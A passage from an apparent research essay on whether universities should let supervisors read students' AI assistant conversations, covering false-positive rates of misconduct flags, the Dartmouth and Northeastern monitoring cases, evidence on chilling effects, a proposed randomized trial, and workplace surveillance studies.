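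Clark describes an accurate record that misled people. A student missed several weeks after a bereavement, the system marked her as disengaged, and she began to receive generic messages that upset her. "She wasn't failing. She was grieving," her lecturer told Clark. The lecturer knew this, but the flag didn't include the reason. Anyone who saw it a year later, while choosing between applicants for a teaching post, would have had to guess why she was absent.

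### Most of the students a flag catches may be innocent

Errors matter more when software flags misconduct, because they can end a student's degree. Even an accurate detector produces many false accusations when misconduct is rare. For example, if 50 of a university's 1,000 students misuse AI, software that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 40 students correctly and about 48 wrongly.

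People often read "wrong only 5% of the time" to mean that a flagged student is 95% likely to be guilty. The 5% describes innocent students, and an official with a list of flagged students needs to know something else: how many of the people on that list are innocent. The answer depends on how common misuse is, even if the software never changes:

| Students who misuse AI, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent students among those flagged |
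|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 50 of 58 |
| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 48 of 88 |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 of 200 |

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the middle case, a second check with the same accuracy would confirm 32 of the 40 flagged students who misused AI and only about 2 of the 48 who did not, although 18 of the 50 who misused it would now go undetected. A supervisor who opens the session summary that triggered the flag is hardly making a second check, because he is reading the same evidence again and already expects to find something. A conversation with the student, or a look at her drafts, would come closer to an independent check.

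These numbers are illustrative. Real error rates for flags on AI conversations will depend on the product and on what a university counts as misuse, which is unsettled. Examiners might disagree about whether Ruta's five requests for an explanation show diligence or over-reliance.

### When support data becomes evidence

Data collected to help students can become evidence against them without anybody planning it. The Open University had introduced its dashboard to find students who needed support, but six of the tutors said that it gave them material for a difficult conversation, and one described it as "additional evidence to kind of throw at students" in a dispute. A tutor who has to tell a student that she has not done the work will naturally use whatever data the dashboard shows.

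Dartmouth's medical school went much further with its Canvas logs in 2021. It had used them to track students' activity during remote exams without their knowledge, according to a summary of New York Times reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Seven of the 17 students the school accused had their cases dismissed early. In one of those cases, administrators accepted that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data". In April, according to the Sun Journal, a school committee recommended expulsion for three students and lesser sanctions for seven others. Some students said the school had coerced them into confessing.

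By June the school had dropped every case. KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students* quotes the dean's email, which cited new information from the learning platform's provider. The dean apologised, and the students' transcripts do not mention the proceedings. A committee of professionals had been ready to end three medical careers on evidence that the school abandoned two months later, although the reversal does not prove that nobody cheated.

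The clean transcripts matter as much as the apology, because a note about an honour-code charge could have come up in a student's applications for hospital posts. Teachers' memories are harder to erase, and those who heard the accusation in March may remember it longer than the June email.

A committee reviewing AI conversations would face different doubts from the one that led Dartmouth to drop its cases. A prompt from the evening before an exam proves that a student asked about heart failure, but not whether she was revising or had already seen the exam paper.

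### Scores, visas and the people who judge supervisors

Scores can also weaken staff's professional judgement. One academic told Clark they had expected the analytics to make it easier to help students early. After a while the work became chasing students over scores the academic did not fully understand, and "it started to erode my professional judgement". Another received flags without any training or any idea how the algorithm worked. Neither had to follow the system, but lecturers have a reason to do so, because they can point to the software if a flag is wrong but must explain their decision if they wrongly ignore one.

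Students also adjust to the score. One told Clark about reopening documents they had already read, just to raise the numbers, and another worried that studying from a textbook would look like disengagement. Each adjustment makes the score a slightly worse measure of learning and gives a lecturer more reason to distrust it.

For some international students in the UK, a record of low engagement can threaten their right to stay in the country. Universities that sponsor student visas must monitor whether sponsored students engage with their courses, and must tell the Home Office when they stop sponsoring someone. A month of low engagement may bring a home student a worried email, but it may lead to a sponsored student losing her visa. The person who vouches for her attendance, often the supervisor if she is a doctoral student, therefore has a power over her that they don't have over home students.

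The duty concerns participation in a course, and a university can meet it without reading anyone's conversations. It might still count activity in an AI assistant, because the data is already there and looks precise. A sponsored student who works in a laboratory, reads on paper and rarely uses the assistant would then have reason to open it just to be counted. The students in Tsai and colleagues' focus groups knew that their university held immigration data about them but were not sure who could see it.

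Supervisors face scrutiny too. According to *Occupational Stress in Chinese Higher Education Institutions*, graduation rates and thesis quality directly affect supervisors' appraisals and their recruitment of new students. Several Chinese universities have suspended supervisors or removed them from the register after their former students were accused of plagiarism. Supervisors in that position have good reason to want access to transcripts, partly to protect themselves. They can then use students' logs to prove they were paying attention, which passes the pressure on to students.

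Monitoring supervisors could protect students if it recorded how supervisors treat them. Graduation rates measure this only roughly. A supervisor can even keep his rate up by easing out a struggling student before she counts as a failure, and a risk flag would show him which students to ease out.

### How students push back

In 2022, Northeastern University in Boston put occupancy sensors under graduate students' desks, where the students could physically remove them. On 16 September, a senior administrator emailed faculty in one of its research buildings about a study of desk use. According to Silverman, in *NU administration removes occupancy sensors in ISEC*, the email promised that the sensors would not identify individuals, rate performance or pass information to supervisors. Workers installed them ten days later without telling the students. In *It's Not Science, Just Surveillance (and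 it's Under Your Desk)*, a doctoral student's own account of the protest against the sensors, von Hippel (2022) writes that they were at groin level.

One of the monitored laboratories belonged to the university's cybersecurity and privacy institute. Within days, a doctoral student there, Xenia Dragon, had reverse-engineered the devices with colleagues and was receiving all their data, without having to break any encryption. The provost still maintained that the sensors could not identify specific individuals. The devices detected only that somebody was at a desk, but desks were assigned, so anyone with a seating plan could work out who it was.

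More than 250 students, staff and faculty signed an open letter, most of them within a day. Some students peeled off the sensors and arranged them on a table to spell "NO!". On 6 October the administrator held a town hall meeting, and that afternoon he announced that the university would remove the sensors. Inside Higher Ed reported on his memo, which made the removal permanent.

The students won in about ten days, but they had advantages that Ruta does not. They found the devices themselves and understood how they worked, they acted together, and their professors openly supported them. A supervision dashboard has no device under the desk for students to find, and each student sees at most her own line of it. One faculty member at Northeastern proposed door-lock records as an alternative to compare with the sensors, which suggests that an existing log attracts much less attention than a new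 device.

Pushing back was riskier at Dartmouth, because the school was deciding whether the protesters' classmates could become doctors. NHPR's *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* reports that medical students held a silent protest outside the dean's office on 21 April 2021. Two weeks earlier, during the controversy, the school had issued a social media policy that restricted students. FIRE, an American civil liberties organisation, says in its case summary *Dartmouth College* that many of the students who complained publicly did so anonymously.

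Most resistance is quieter. Some of the students Clark interviewed ignored their dashboards, and one described people joking about getting "a red score again". A lecturer declined to build the dashboard into teaching because clicks could not capture meaningful learning. Resignation was more common than protest. Several students and staff disliked the system but assumed it was there to stay, and one academic supposed that students felt they had to accept it or not go to university. Havinen, Dang and Rousi's review of 11 articles, *Ethical concerns and suggested mitigation strategies related to student-facing learning analytics dashboards*, concludes that students should not have to give up their data to take a course.

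### When visibility favours the weaker party

Being visible helped students in several of these cases, and usually they could see something in return. At Northeastern, Dragon could read the same signals as the university, so she could test its claim about anonymity. At Dartmouth, the logs that supported the charges also helped to undo those charges after outside experts examined the data. EFF concluded that schools that look for technical evidence of cheating must also bring in technical expertise, follow due process and offer a real route of appeal. Ruta can't use any of that advice, because she doesn't know which log lines produced her amber dot.

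Clark's comparison of the seven universities supports the same conclusion. Students and staff described the systems as supportive where staff could adjust and explain the warning thresholds, a person reviewed each alert before anyone contacted the student, and the first message was a friendly invitation. They described surveillance where the system had fixed traffic-light ratings and sent automatic messages. The sample is small, and universities that take this care may treat students better in other ways too. Still, the software did much the same job in both kinds of university, and the difference was in what people did after it flagged a student and before the student was contacted.

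The student whom support staff had contacted also thought that lecturers with a record "aren't just assuming things", which put the two sides on a more equal footing. A record of a quiet student's work might correct a supervisor who privately believes she is lazy, when nothing else would. This works best for students whose effort others tend to overlook, provided the record captures it.

Ruta's log includes the exchange in which she corrected her data. If she could open the log, choose that exchange and take it to her supervisor, he might judge her more fairly. Under her university's arrangement, he receives the summary first, and it mentions that she expressed doubts about continuing.

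## Do students hold back when their AI conversations can be read?

Suppose Ruta finds out at the end of the month that her supervisor has been receiving the summaries. The next month she might ask her assistant fewer questions, word them more carefully, delete some afterwards, or take the awkward ones to a free chatbot on her phone. She might also carry on as before.

Several researchers expect students to hold back when their AI conversations can be read. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026), by a team at Kyushu University in Japan, describes a summary tool for teachers that doesn't show raw chats by default, partly because showing them could discourage students from seeking help. Favero and colleagues similarly worry that readable chats could discourage trial and error. Both groups assume this effect without demonstrating it.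 Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied whether teachers could read students' AI chats, although researchers have run comparable experiments on employees. The closest substitute is a study of people who share an AI account. Surveys about monitoring software in schools and studies of students whose universities record their clicks are less direct evidence.

### People who share an AI account

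People who share a ChatGPT account use one login and see one list of past chats, so each can open the others' conversations. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 adults in South Korea who shared an AI service account, usually for ChatGPT and often to save money, and interviewed 36 people for 45 to 60 minutes each. Of those surveyed, 45% shared with family, 26% with friends, 23% with coworkers and 8% with strangers.

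Interviewees who shared AI accounts described limiting what they typed and hiding some of their chats. One wrote more formally and politely because co-users could see the exact wording. Another thought about asking for a fortune based on a birth date, but didn't. Some people deleted or edited the history after a chat, and others used temporary chats or opened separate free accounts for a few private questions. Song and colleagues found these habits in all four kinds of sharing they studied, which differed in whether the account's owner used it and whether people split the cost.

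One interviewee, who led a team at her company, feared much the same judgement that Ruta might. She shared an account with about seven users and deleted everything because some of them might think "she doesn't even know this". She was presumably senior to many of them, so people can fear looking ignorant even to readers with little power over them.

The interviewees had good reason to be careful. When survey respondents described the rules of their accounts, they mentioned privacy most often, in 57 of 91 coded answers. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted opening other people's chats. A married couple who shared one account disagreed about whether they could read each other's chats.

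Some people wrote for their readers instead. The team leader also polished the wording of her English exercises to make her English come across better, and another interviewee hoped that their messages would "rub off in a good way". A student who wrote this way for her supervisor would fill the log with clever questions, and he would learn less about what she did not understand.

The evidence is self-reported, and Song and colleagues do not report how many people held back. They also had no comparison group with private accounts. One interviewee would probably have avoided personal topics even on an unshared account, so sharing probably did not cause all of the restraint. However, the people who most dislike having their conversations read had probably never agreed to share an account, so the study may understate how people react when they have no choice.

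### When the reader is a supervisor

Most of the co-users in South Korea could do little to each other beyond causing embarrassment. A supervisor can delay a thesis or write a lukewarm reference, so a student has more to lose from a foolish question. Familiarity may also make students hold back. When a friend proposed that four friends share an account, one interviewee preferred sharing with strangers, because close friends made them more self-conscious. A doctoral student also knows her supervisor well, and will meet him again within weeks.

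Students already hide their use of AI from people who might judge them. In mid-2024, *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 97 college students who used AI in their academic work. Only nine always disclosed it. Of the other 88, 54% felt that others would judge them, 44% expected a penalty and 37% felt that using AI was cheating. But 52 of the 97 had permission to use AI, so at least 43 students with permission did not always disclose their use.

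The effect could also be weaker for students. A supervisor who reads a question about random effects might explain them, which a sibling probably wouldn't, and some students would accept the embarrassment to get that help. Reading other people's chats also reminded the Korean interviewees that others could read theirs, and one compared it to looking in a mirror. Ruta cannot open her supervisor's log, so after a few weeks she might forget that he can open hers.

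Students would probably ask fewer basic questions if a supervisor could read them than if a friend could, because basic questions bear on the competence the supervisor is judging. Students might still get answers, since they can open a free account as easily as the Korean interviewees did. The supervisor would then see few questions in the log and could not tell whether a student needed no help or had found it elsewhere.

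### Students whose universities record their clicks

Tsai, Whitelock-Wainwright and Gašević (2020), in *The privacy paradox and its implications for learning analytics*, surveyed 674 students at one UK university, about a tenth of those invited. Almost a third were doctoral students. Two thirds of respondents strongly agreed that the university should ideally ask for further consent before using their data for a new purpose, but only 42% strongly agreed that it would do so in practice. Many of these students therefore seem to have had doubts about function creep before the university formally introduced learning analytics to them.

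Few had done anything about it. The researchers also ran six focus groups with 26 students. None could remember what they had consented to at enrolment, and only one said he had read the whole data policy. Researchers call this gap between strong opinions and little action the privacy paradox.

The paradox may not apply to AI chats that a supervisor can read. A student who needs the lecture slides has to open them even if her clicks are logged, but she can choose not to type an embarrassing question, and nobody will notice. Tsai and colleagues also did not set out to measure behaviour, and they think some of the students were resigned rather than unconcerned.

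Trust affected what students would share. Students in the focus groups most trusted their personal tutors, the staff who look after a student's general progress and welfare. One was happy to share data with her tutor because it would help her develop. Another asked what would happen if the university paired a student with the wrong tutor, and a third said tutors should not pass the information on to other students.

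For *Student perspectives on their digital footprint in virtual learning environments* (2023), Rakow, Upsher and colleagues held twelve focus groups in 2020 with 44 undergraduates from three UK universities. They asked how the students felt about lecturers seeing their activity on the course website. Several had not known that lecturers could see it, and one replied, "They do? Wait? What? Really?"

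The students who did not mind mostly thought that lecturers would not look at the data or could not learn much from it. One compared it to being seen "rummaging around" in lecture notes and thought that the data contained nothing sensitive. That reason would not apply to AI conversations, which can include sensitive matters such as Ruta's logged question about leaving the doctorate.

Other students were anxious. One felt "like there's like a presence over me", and another would feel betrayed by a personal tutor who judged them from their data. A tutor had told one student off in front of classmates for not looking at course material, when the student had personal reasons they did not want to discuss. Several wanted staff to judge their finished work and not the steps towards it, which are mostly what an AI feedback log records.

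Rakow and colleagues asked only one question about this and did not examine whether anyone studied differently as a result. They also cite a 2020 study by Jones and colleagues as evidence that students see potential value in learning analytics, so the worried students in their groups may not be typical.

Students can also hold back because the rules are unclear. Wilson's (2026) *Surveillance imaginaries among Chinese taught postgraduate students studying in the UK* presents 15 short fictional stories about everyday study, which she produced with a small group of informants, most of whom had experience of Chinese education. She had planned to ask students directly about monitoring but concluded that the subject needed a more careful approach. In several stories, students log in or upload work mainly to look compliant, especially where visas or progress checks are at stake. Some characters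 avoid topics they guess are off limits, although nobody has said so. Others see monitoring as care and feel neglected when nobody notices them.

Fiction cannot show how many students behave this way. But if some do, a survey with questions only about privacy would miss them, because they have nothing to hide and are trying not to break a rule that may not exist.

### Monitoring software in American schools

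Many American schools use software that tracks what pupils do online. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Research Uncovers Widespread Use of Questionable Technologies in K-12 Schools*, 88% of teachers reported such software at their school, but only 45% of parents knew that their child's school used it. This nonprofit campaigns on digital rights, so it has a position on monitoring, but it surveys large samples.

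The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) found that monitoring in schools still regularly led to disciplinary action, contact with the police and the disclosure of students' sexuality or gender identity without their consent. The center's *Hand in Hand*, published in October 2025, concludes that monitoring remains ubiquitous and continues to harm students. According to the trade publication Government Technology, it draws on a survey of 1,030 high school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents conducted between June and August 2025. These harms give students good reason to be careful, but they result from what students typed, so they don't show what students left out.

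*2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* covers 193,603 students in 1,454 school districts, or about twelve conversations per student. It comes from Securly, a company that sells monitoring software to schools. Securly's software flags conversations that may involve self-harm, bullying, violence or a similar concern, so that somebody can intervene. The software deflected some of the content in just over a fifth of the conversations, apparently because the student had raised something that the district's rules did not allow.

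So monitoring does not silence students altogether, although many may not know they are monitored. The count cannot include questions that students typed into their own phones or never asked, and Securly gives no figures for unmonitored students. The average of 133 students per district could mean that schools have introduced the tools in only a few classes, or that most students ask their questions elsewhere.

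Securly's own assistant handled 28% of the conversations in Securly's earlier count, *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days*, and 19% in the later one. Students may have moved away from it because it belongs to the company that monitors them. It is at least as likely that schools switched to Gemini, whose share rose from 21% to 39% and whose conversations Securly also monitors.

### Chilling effect or useful restraint?

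Teachers want monitoring to prevent some requests. A student who does not ask for a finished essay because her teacher would see the request may learn more by writing it herself. Some teachers in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), a study of AI in school classrooms, thought that monitoring might motivate students. In Adnin and colleagues' survey, 33% of students often or always copied AI answers almost word for word, and 61% reworked answers so that they would not look AI-written, both of which a teacher could discover by reading the transcripts.

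Students whose AI conversations can be read may give up useful requests as well as questionable ones. Ruta might stop asking the assistant to rewrite a paragraph or even to check whether it makes sense, because she does not know which request her supervisor would call over-reliance. He could reduce this problem by telling her in advance that she can ask for as many explanations as she likes, however basic.

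Surveys of what students want are a poor guide to which requests they would stop making if their conversations could be read. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 secondary school students in China about AI tutors for mathematics. When stuck, 66% wanted hints and only 3% wanted the answer. Asked what an AI tutor should never do, 55% wrote that it should never give the answer directly. The survey was anonymous, but the students' teachers had passed on the invitation, and these are the answers that teachers would hope to read. The same students' chat logs from the night before a deadline might show more requests for answers.

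### Students who do not mind

In Li and colleagues' survey, 61% of students found it acceptable for an AI tutor to use data about how they worked, and 8% found it unacceptable. More students would let it use their common types of mistake (73%) than data on whether they were paying attention (35%). They seemed to mind being watched more than having their errors analysed. If they felt the same about teachers, few would hold back because a supervisor could see only which concepts they found difficult.

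However, Li and colleagues asked what the AI could use, not what a teacher could see. A student may be happy for the AI to use the fact that she keeps confusing two formulas, but reluctant to let a teacher see it if that teacher might write her reference.

Two small studies of secondary school students using ChatGPT also found little concern about privacy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education* (2026), five students raised it, mostly wondering whether anyone could see what they asked. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), four of 36 students raised it, fewer than the 11 who reported anxiety, mainly because the constant suggestions for revision made them feel that their work would never be good enough. Neither study was designed to test the effect of a teacher reading the chats.

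Some students want staff to look more closely. One undergraduate in Rakow and colleagues' focus groups wanted lecturers to notice when a student with good grades missed an assignment, because otherwise "we are just cattle".

A teacher with 28 years' experience, quoted in *Mind the Trust Gap*, thought that students' fear depended on the teacher's personality and "the fundamental relationship of trust". This fits what Tsai and colleagues heard about personal tutors, but teachers may not know when a student is afraid of them.

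Many teachers also don't want to read every conversation. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up classroom chatbots, one teacher said automatic flags would be "our go-to" instead of checking each conversation. Another thought parents might object to teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times". But as in the panopticon, students may still be cautious even if their teacher rarely looks.

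Even if most students do not mind, the few who do may be the ones who most need help. A postgraduate in Tsai and colleagues' focus groups suspected that students in difficulty would be the most likely to opt out of data collection, and that the university would then miss the people it should be helping.

The same could happen with questions. Suppose that in a course of 100 students, 90 ask the assistant ten questions each and ten struggling students ask thirty each, 1,200 in total. If the struggling students learn that their teacher can read the log and cut back to ten each, the total falls by only a sixth, to 1,000, but all 100 students now seem to be coping equally well on the dashboard.

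Those ten might not take their questions to a teacher either. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) describes a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult.

### A trial with three groups

An experiment could settle much of this question, and software that could support one already exists. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes a classroom pilot in which Colleague AI gave teachers their students' full chat logs, a summary of each conversation and lists of the most common questions across the class.

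The trial would use one AI tutor in one subject, such as introductory statistics. Researchers would randomly assign classes to three groups. In the first, only the student could read the chats. In the second, the teacher would also receive a summary of each chat. In the third, the teacher could read the full transcripts. A notice above the chat window would truthfully tell students who could read their chats.

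Researchers should assign whole classes because students talk to each other. If two neighbours in a lecture had different notices, the one with private chats might stop believing hers. But this makes the trial much larger. Suppose students with private chats ask 20 questions a term on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16 at the usual 5% significance level. If they could assign students individually, each group would need:

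2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 4)² ≈ 220 students

Students in the same class resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With 25 students per class and 5% of the variation between classes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, to about 485 students per group. The whole trial would need roughly 60 classes, more than most departments could supply.

Researchers would count each student's questions and how many of them were basic, meaning about material that the course or its prerequisites had already covered. The people sorting the questions should not know which group each question came from. A test later in the term, taken without the AI tutor, would show whether students who asked fewer questions had also learned less.

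Teachers who read the chats may also help the students, which could hide how much students lose by asking less. To separate the two effects, teachers could agree not to open any chats for the first four weeks. Any difference in the number of questions during that time would come only from students knowing that their teacher could read the chats. Teachers would then use the chats as usual, and the final test scores would reflect both the students' caution and the teachers' help.

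The tutor's log does not record how many students took their questions to another chatbot, and tracking students' phones would add surveillance to the trial. Researchers could instead ask students whether they did this, in a way that protects each answer. Every student tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" does not prove that a student used another chatbot. If 130 of 200 students answer "yes", about 100 of them did so because of the coin, which means about 30 of the roughly 100 who answered honestly had used another chatbot.

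The combination of results would matter more than any single count:

| Result when teachers can read the chats, compared with private chats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer requests for finished work, as many basic questions, test scores the same or better | Useful restraint |
| Fewer basic questions and lower test scores | A chilling effect that harms learning |
| Fewer basic questions, similar test scores, more use of other chatbots | Students ask elsewhere, and the teacher's record becomes misleading |
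| Fewer basic questions only where teachers can read transcripts | Summaries avoid most of the chilling effect, as the Kyushu researchers hope |
| No difference in questions, including among struggling students | Students do not mind, or have stopped noticing the notice |

Researchers would need to look at struggling students separately in every case, for example by identifying them from grades earned before the course began. Otherwise they could miss a large change among a few students when they average the results.

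A trial in taught courses would not settle whether doctoral students hold back, because they have one supervisor for years and depend on that person far more than a first-year student depends on a statistics lecturer. Few universities have enough doctoral students for a trial of this size. But a university that already plans to introduce a supervision dashboard could randomly choose which departments receive it first, then compare how many messages students send before and after. It would need only message counts, which it can often collect without reading the conversations.

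## What has monitoring done in workplaces?

Employers have monitored their staff electronically since the 1980s, and researchers have studied the effects for almost as long. They have run experiments comparing people who know they may be watched with people who are not watched. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this on students' AI conversations. Most of the workplace studies involved records of keystrokes, phone calls, sales or video, and few involved anything as revealing as the questions Ruta asked at midnight.

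### How much monitoring changes stress and performance

Electronic monitoring means using technology to record and analyse how employees work. Two meta-analyses, which combine many studies of the same question into one estimate, have examined it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people in total. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, probably including many of the same studies.

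Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of .11 between monitoring and stress. If 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees were ranked by stress, with a correlation of .11 the more stressed half would include about 54 monitored employees and 46 unmonitored ones.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues | What the second figure means for 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored employees |
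|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | .19 | .11 | 54 against 46 in the more stressed half |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 | −.10 | 46 against 54 in the more satisfied half |
| Performance | .05 | −.01 | 50 against 50 in the better-performing half |
| Rule-breaking | no estimate | .09 | 54 against 46 in the half that breaks more rules |

These effects are small. A difference of eight people in a hundred would be hard to notice in one team, but if students reacted as employees do, a university of 20,000 students would have about 1,600 more people on the stressed side of the line. The estimated effects on performance are too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, although better performance is a main reason employers monitor staff.

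Increased stress was the most consistent result. Ravid and colleagues found correlations of .15 to .19 between monitoring and stress, whether employers monitored to judge performance, to keep records and ensure safety, or for no stated reason. However, no study had measured stress when monitoring was meant to help employees develop, which is the purpose a university would most likely give for a supervision dashboard.

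Short experiments may understate the stress. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratories (.00) but a clear one in real workplaces (.16). One of the laboratory studies had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is a poor model of a job and a worse one of a four-year doctorate. But many of the workplace studies took place in call centres, where the work may be stressful for other reasons, and most did not assign monitoring at random.

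The type of work may explain why the two teams' performance figures differ slightly. In the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring for safety and administration had the largest link with how well people did their core tasks (.20). Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals, because washing hands is a single, well-defined act, unlike most jobs. Monitoring may well work better when the employer wants one act that software can count, and writing a doctoral thesis involves very few such acts.

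### Why monitored employees sometimes break more rules

In a survey by Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks and disregard instructions. This could be because employers install monitoring where staff already misbehave, so they ran an experiment to test whether monitoring causes rule-breaking. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022) reports that the team gave 200 employees in the United States a series of tasks, told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat.

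The researchers' explanation is that surveillance shifts responsibility from the employee to the boss. Fortune (2022) quotes them as saying that monitoring causes employees to "subconsciously feel that they are less responsible for their own conduct". Employees who think the software is now responsible for catching misconduct may treat anything it misses as allowed. *Stripped of agency* (2023), the journal article on this research, argues that fair treatment weakens the effect because employees who trust the organisation to be fair keep more of their sense of control.

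A short experiment cannot show how people behave towards a supervisor they will work with for years. A doctoral student would probably be more cautious about cheating than someone doing a one-off task. Still, the result gives universities reason to doubt that students will misuse AI less just because they know their conversations are being read.

Monitoring can also weaken other measures that reduce misconduct. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, ran an experiment with gig workers, who take short jobs through online platforms. Telling workers about the company's social responsibility or its ethics code reduced misconduct, but also telling them that the company was monitoring them largely cancelled the improvement. A university that puts its honour code and a surveillance notice on the same login page might get less from the code than it expects.

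*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports another field experiment, in which monitoring improved the quality of work only when the incentives were harsh. Monitoring made workers less punctual under every incentive and did not change the 10% share of workers who stole. The researchers think the workers were retaliating for being distrusted. If so, an employer that looked only at the monitored task could believe monitoring was working while workers behaved worse in other ways.

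### Restaurants where monitoring reduced theft

Monitoring improved conduct in a study of American restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) examined sales and theft records from 392 restaurants in five chains that adopted a program called Restaurant Guard. Waiters could steal in several ways, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. The program searched the sales records for these patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the employees involved.

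The vendor's installation team set up the program in restaurants on its own schedule, which was unrelated to how much theft each restaurant had. Although the order was not randomized, restaurants still waiting for the program could therefore show what would have happened without it.

Identifiable theft, which had averaged $108 a week per restaurant, fell by 22%, or about $24. Total revenue rose by much more, $2,975 a week or about 7%, and drink sales rose by about 10.5%. Some of the extra revenue may have come from a drop in theft that the program could not identify. The rest probably came from better service, since customers also tipped slightly more. Waiters earned much of their income from tips, so those who stole less could make up some of the lost income by working harder for customers.

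Most of the improvement came from individual waiters changing their behavior. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave, but they rarely left within two weeks of a report to management, so most seem to have left by choice. Managers gave the other waiters about two extra hours of work a week.

Restaurant Guard had an advantage over risk flags on AI conversations because it reported only cases so blatant that the waiter could not defend them, though it missed a great deal as a result. Few things a student types are as clear as a waiter taking cash without recording it.

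Monitoring may influence only some people, even where misconduct is clear. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment at an American telemarketing company whose staff phoned people for donations and could report donations that nobody had promised. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Some cheated more when monitoring looked weaker, but many did not. A university that monitored every student to deter those who would respond this way would also be monitoring those who would not.

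### Factory workers behind a curtain

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied productivity at a factory in China that was then the world's second largest producer of mobile phones. Managers could see the production lines across an open floor. Bernstein placed observers among the workers as ordinary employees and learned that people on the lines hid what they were doing, using codes and other methods that took effort.

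Some of the practices workers hid were better ways to do their tasks, which they kept from managers because they differed from the official method. Bernstein then ran an experiment in which some lines worked behind a curtain that hid them from managers. Output on those lines rose, and the gain lasted. Workers behind the curtain could still see one another, so they could share techniques and correct mistakes without first having to explain them to a superior.

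Managers in the restaurants and the factory were looking at different things, which may be why the results seem opposite. Restaurant managers received reports of one forbidden act, and nobody combed through honest work. Factory managers could see everything, including experiments that looked like disobedience until they succeeded. A supervisor with transcript access is much closer to the factory manager, because he sees a student's false starts along with any misuse, and the false starts are far more common.

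The curtain gave a group of factory workers privacy, and an AI assistant could do something similar by letting a few doctoral students share conversations that no supervisor can open. The students might not use it freely, since the Koreans who shared ChatGPT accounts hid things from friends and relatives. Doctoral students in one department may also be competing for the same post, whereas the factory workers shared an interest in higher output.

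### An algorithm or a person watching

With a supervision dashboard, software processes the conversation before the supervisor reads it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared reactions to monitoring by software and by people in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 107 adults recalled a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy under the AI and a stronger wish to resist it. Their memories may be inaccurate, and the situations they recalled may not be comparable, so participants in the next two experiments were actually monitored.

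In one experiment, 157 students at an American university worked in small groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored each group. The feed was only a Zoom account that the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone thinking of attractions. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them came up with 6.1 ideas on average, against 8.4 for those with a human observer. Afterwards, about 31% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the others.

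The research assistant had spoken to the groups, while the AI had sent text, which could explain part of the gap. A further experiment with 117 participants therefore used written messages for both groups and kept both observers in the meeting throughout. The AI group still produced fewer ideas, 6.2 compared with 7.7, and reported less autonomy.

The participants' lower sense of autonomy seemed to explain their complaints, but it did not account for their having fewer ideas. People did worse with an AI observer than with a human one, but no group worked unobserved, so the experiments cannot show how either compares with privacy. The participants also knew the observer mainly through a discouraging message, whereas a student's AI assistant spends most of its time answering her questions.

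Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect algorithms to judge behaviour without its context. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025), a paper on people who do small paid tasks online, argues that this loss of context shapes whether workers comply or resist. Ruta's dashboard also removed context, reducing a month's work to one amber dot.

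But people can also prefer being monitored by software. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) propose that tracking feels less unpleasant when people believe that no human sees the results, because they then experience it as information. Schlund and Zitek describe that research as finding that people felt more autonomy when an algorithm both tracked them and gave the feedback than when a person gave it. The two findings fit together if people dislike software that judges them on someone else's behalf but don't mind software that only informs them. Ruta's university chose the less popular arrangement, in which her assistant answers her questions but also reports to the man who will judge her thesis.

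### Staff whose employers hold their AI conversations

Companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise get the same compliance interface and usage reports as universities, so a manager with access could rank team members by how many messages they send.

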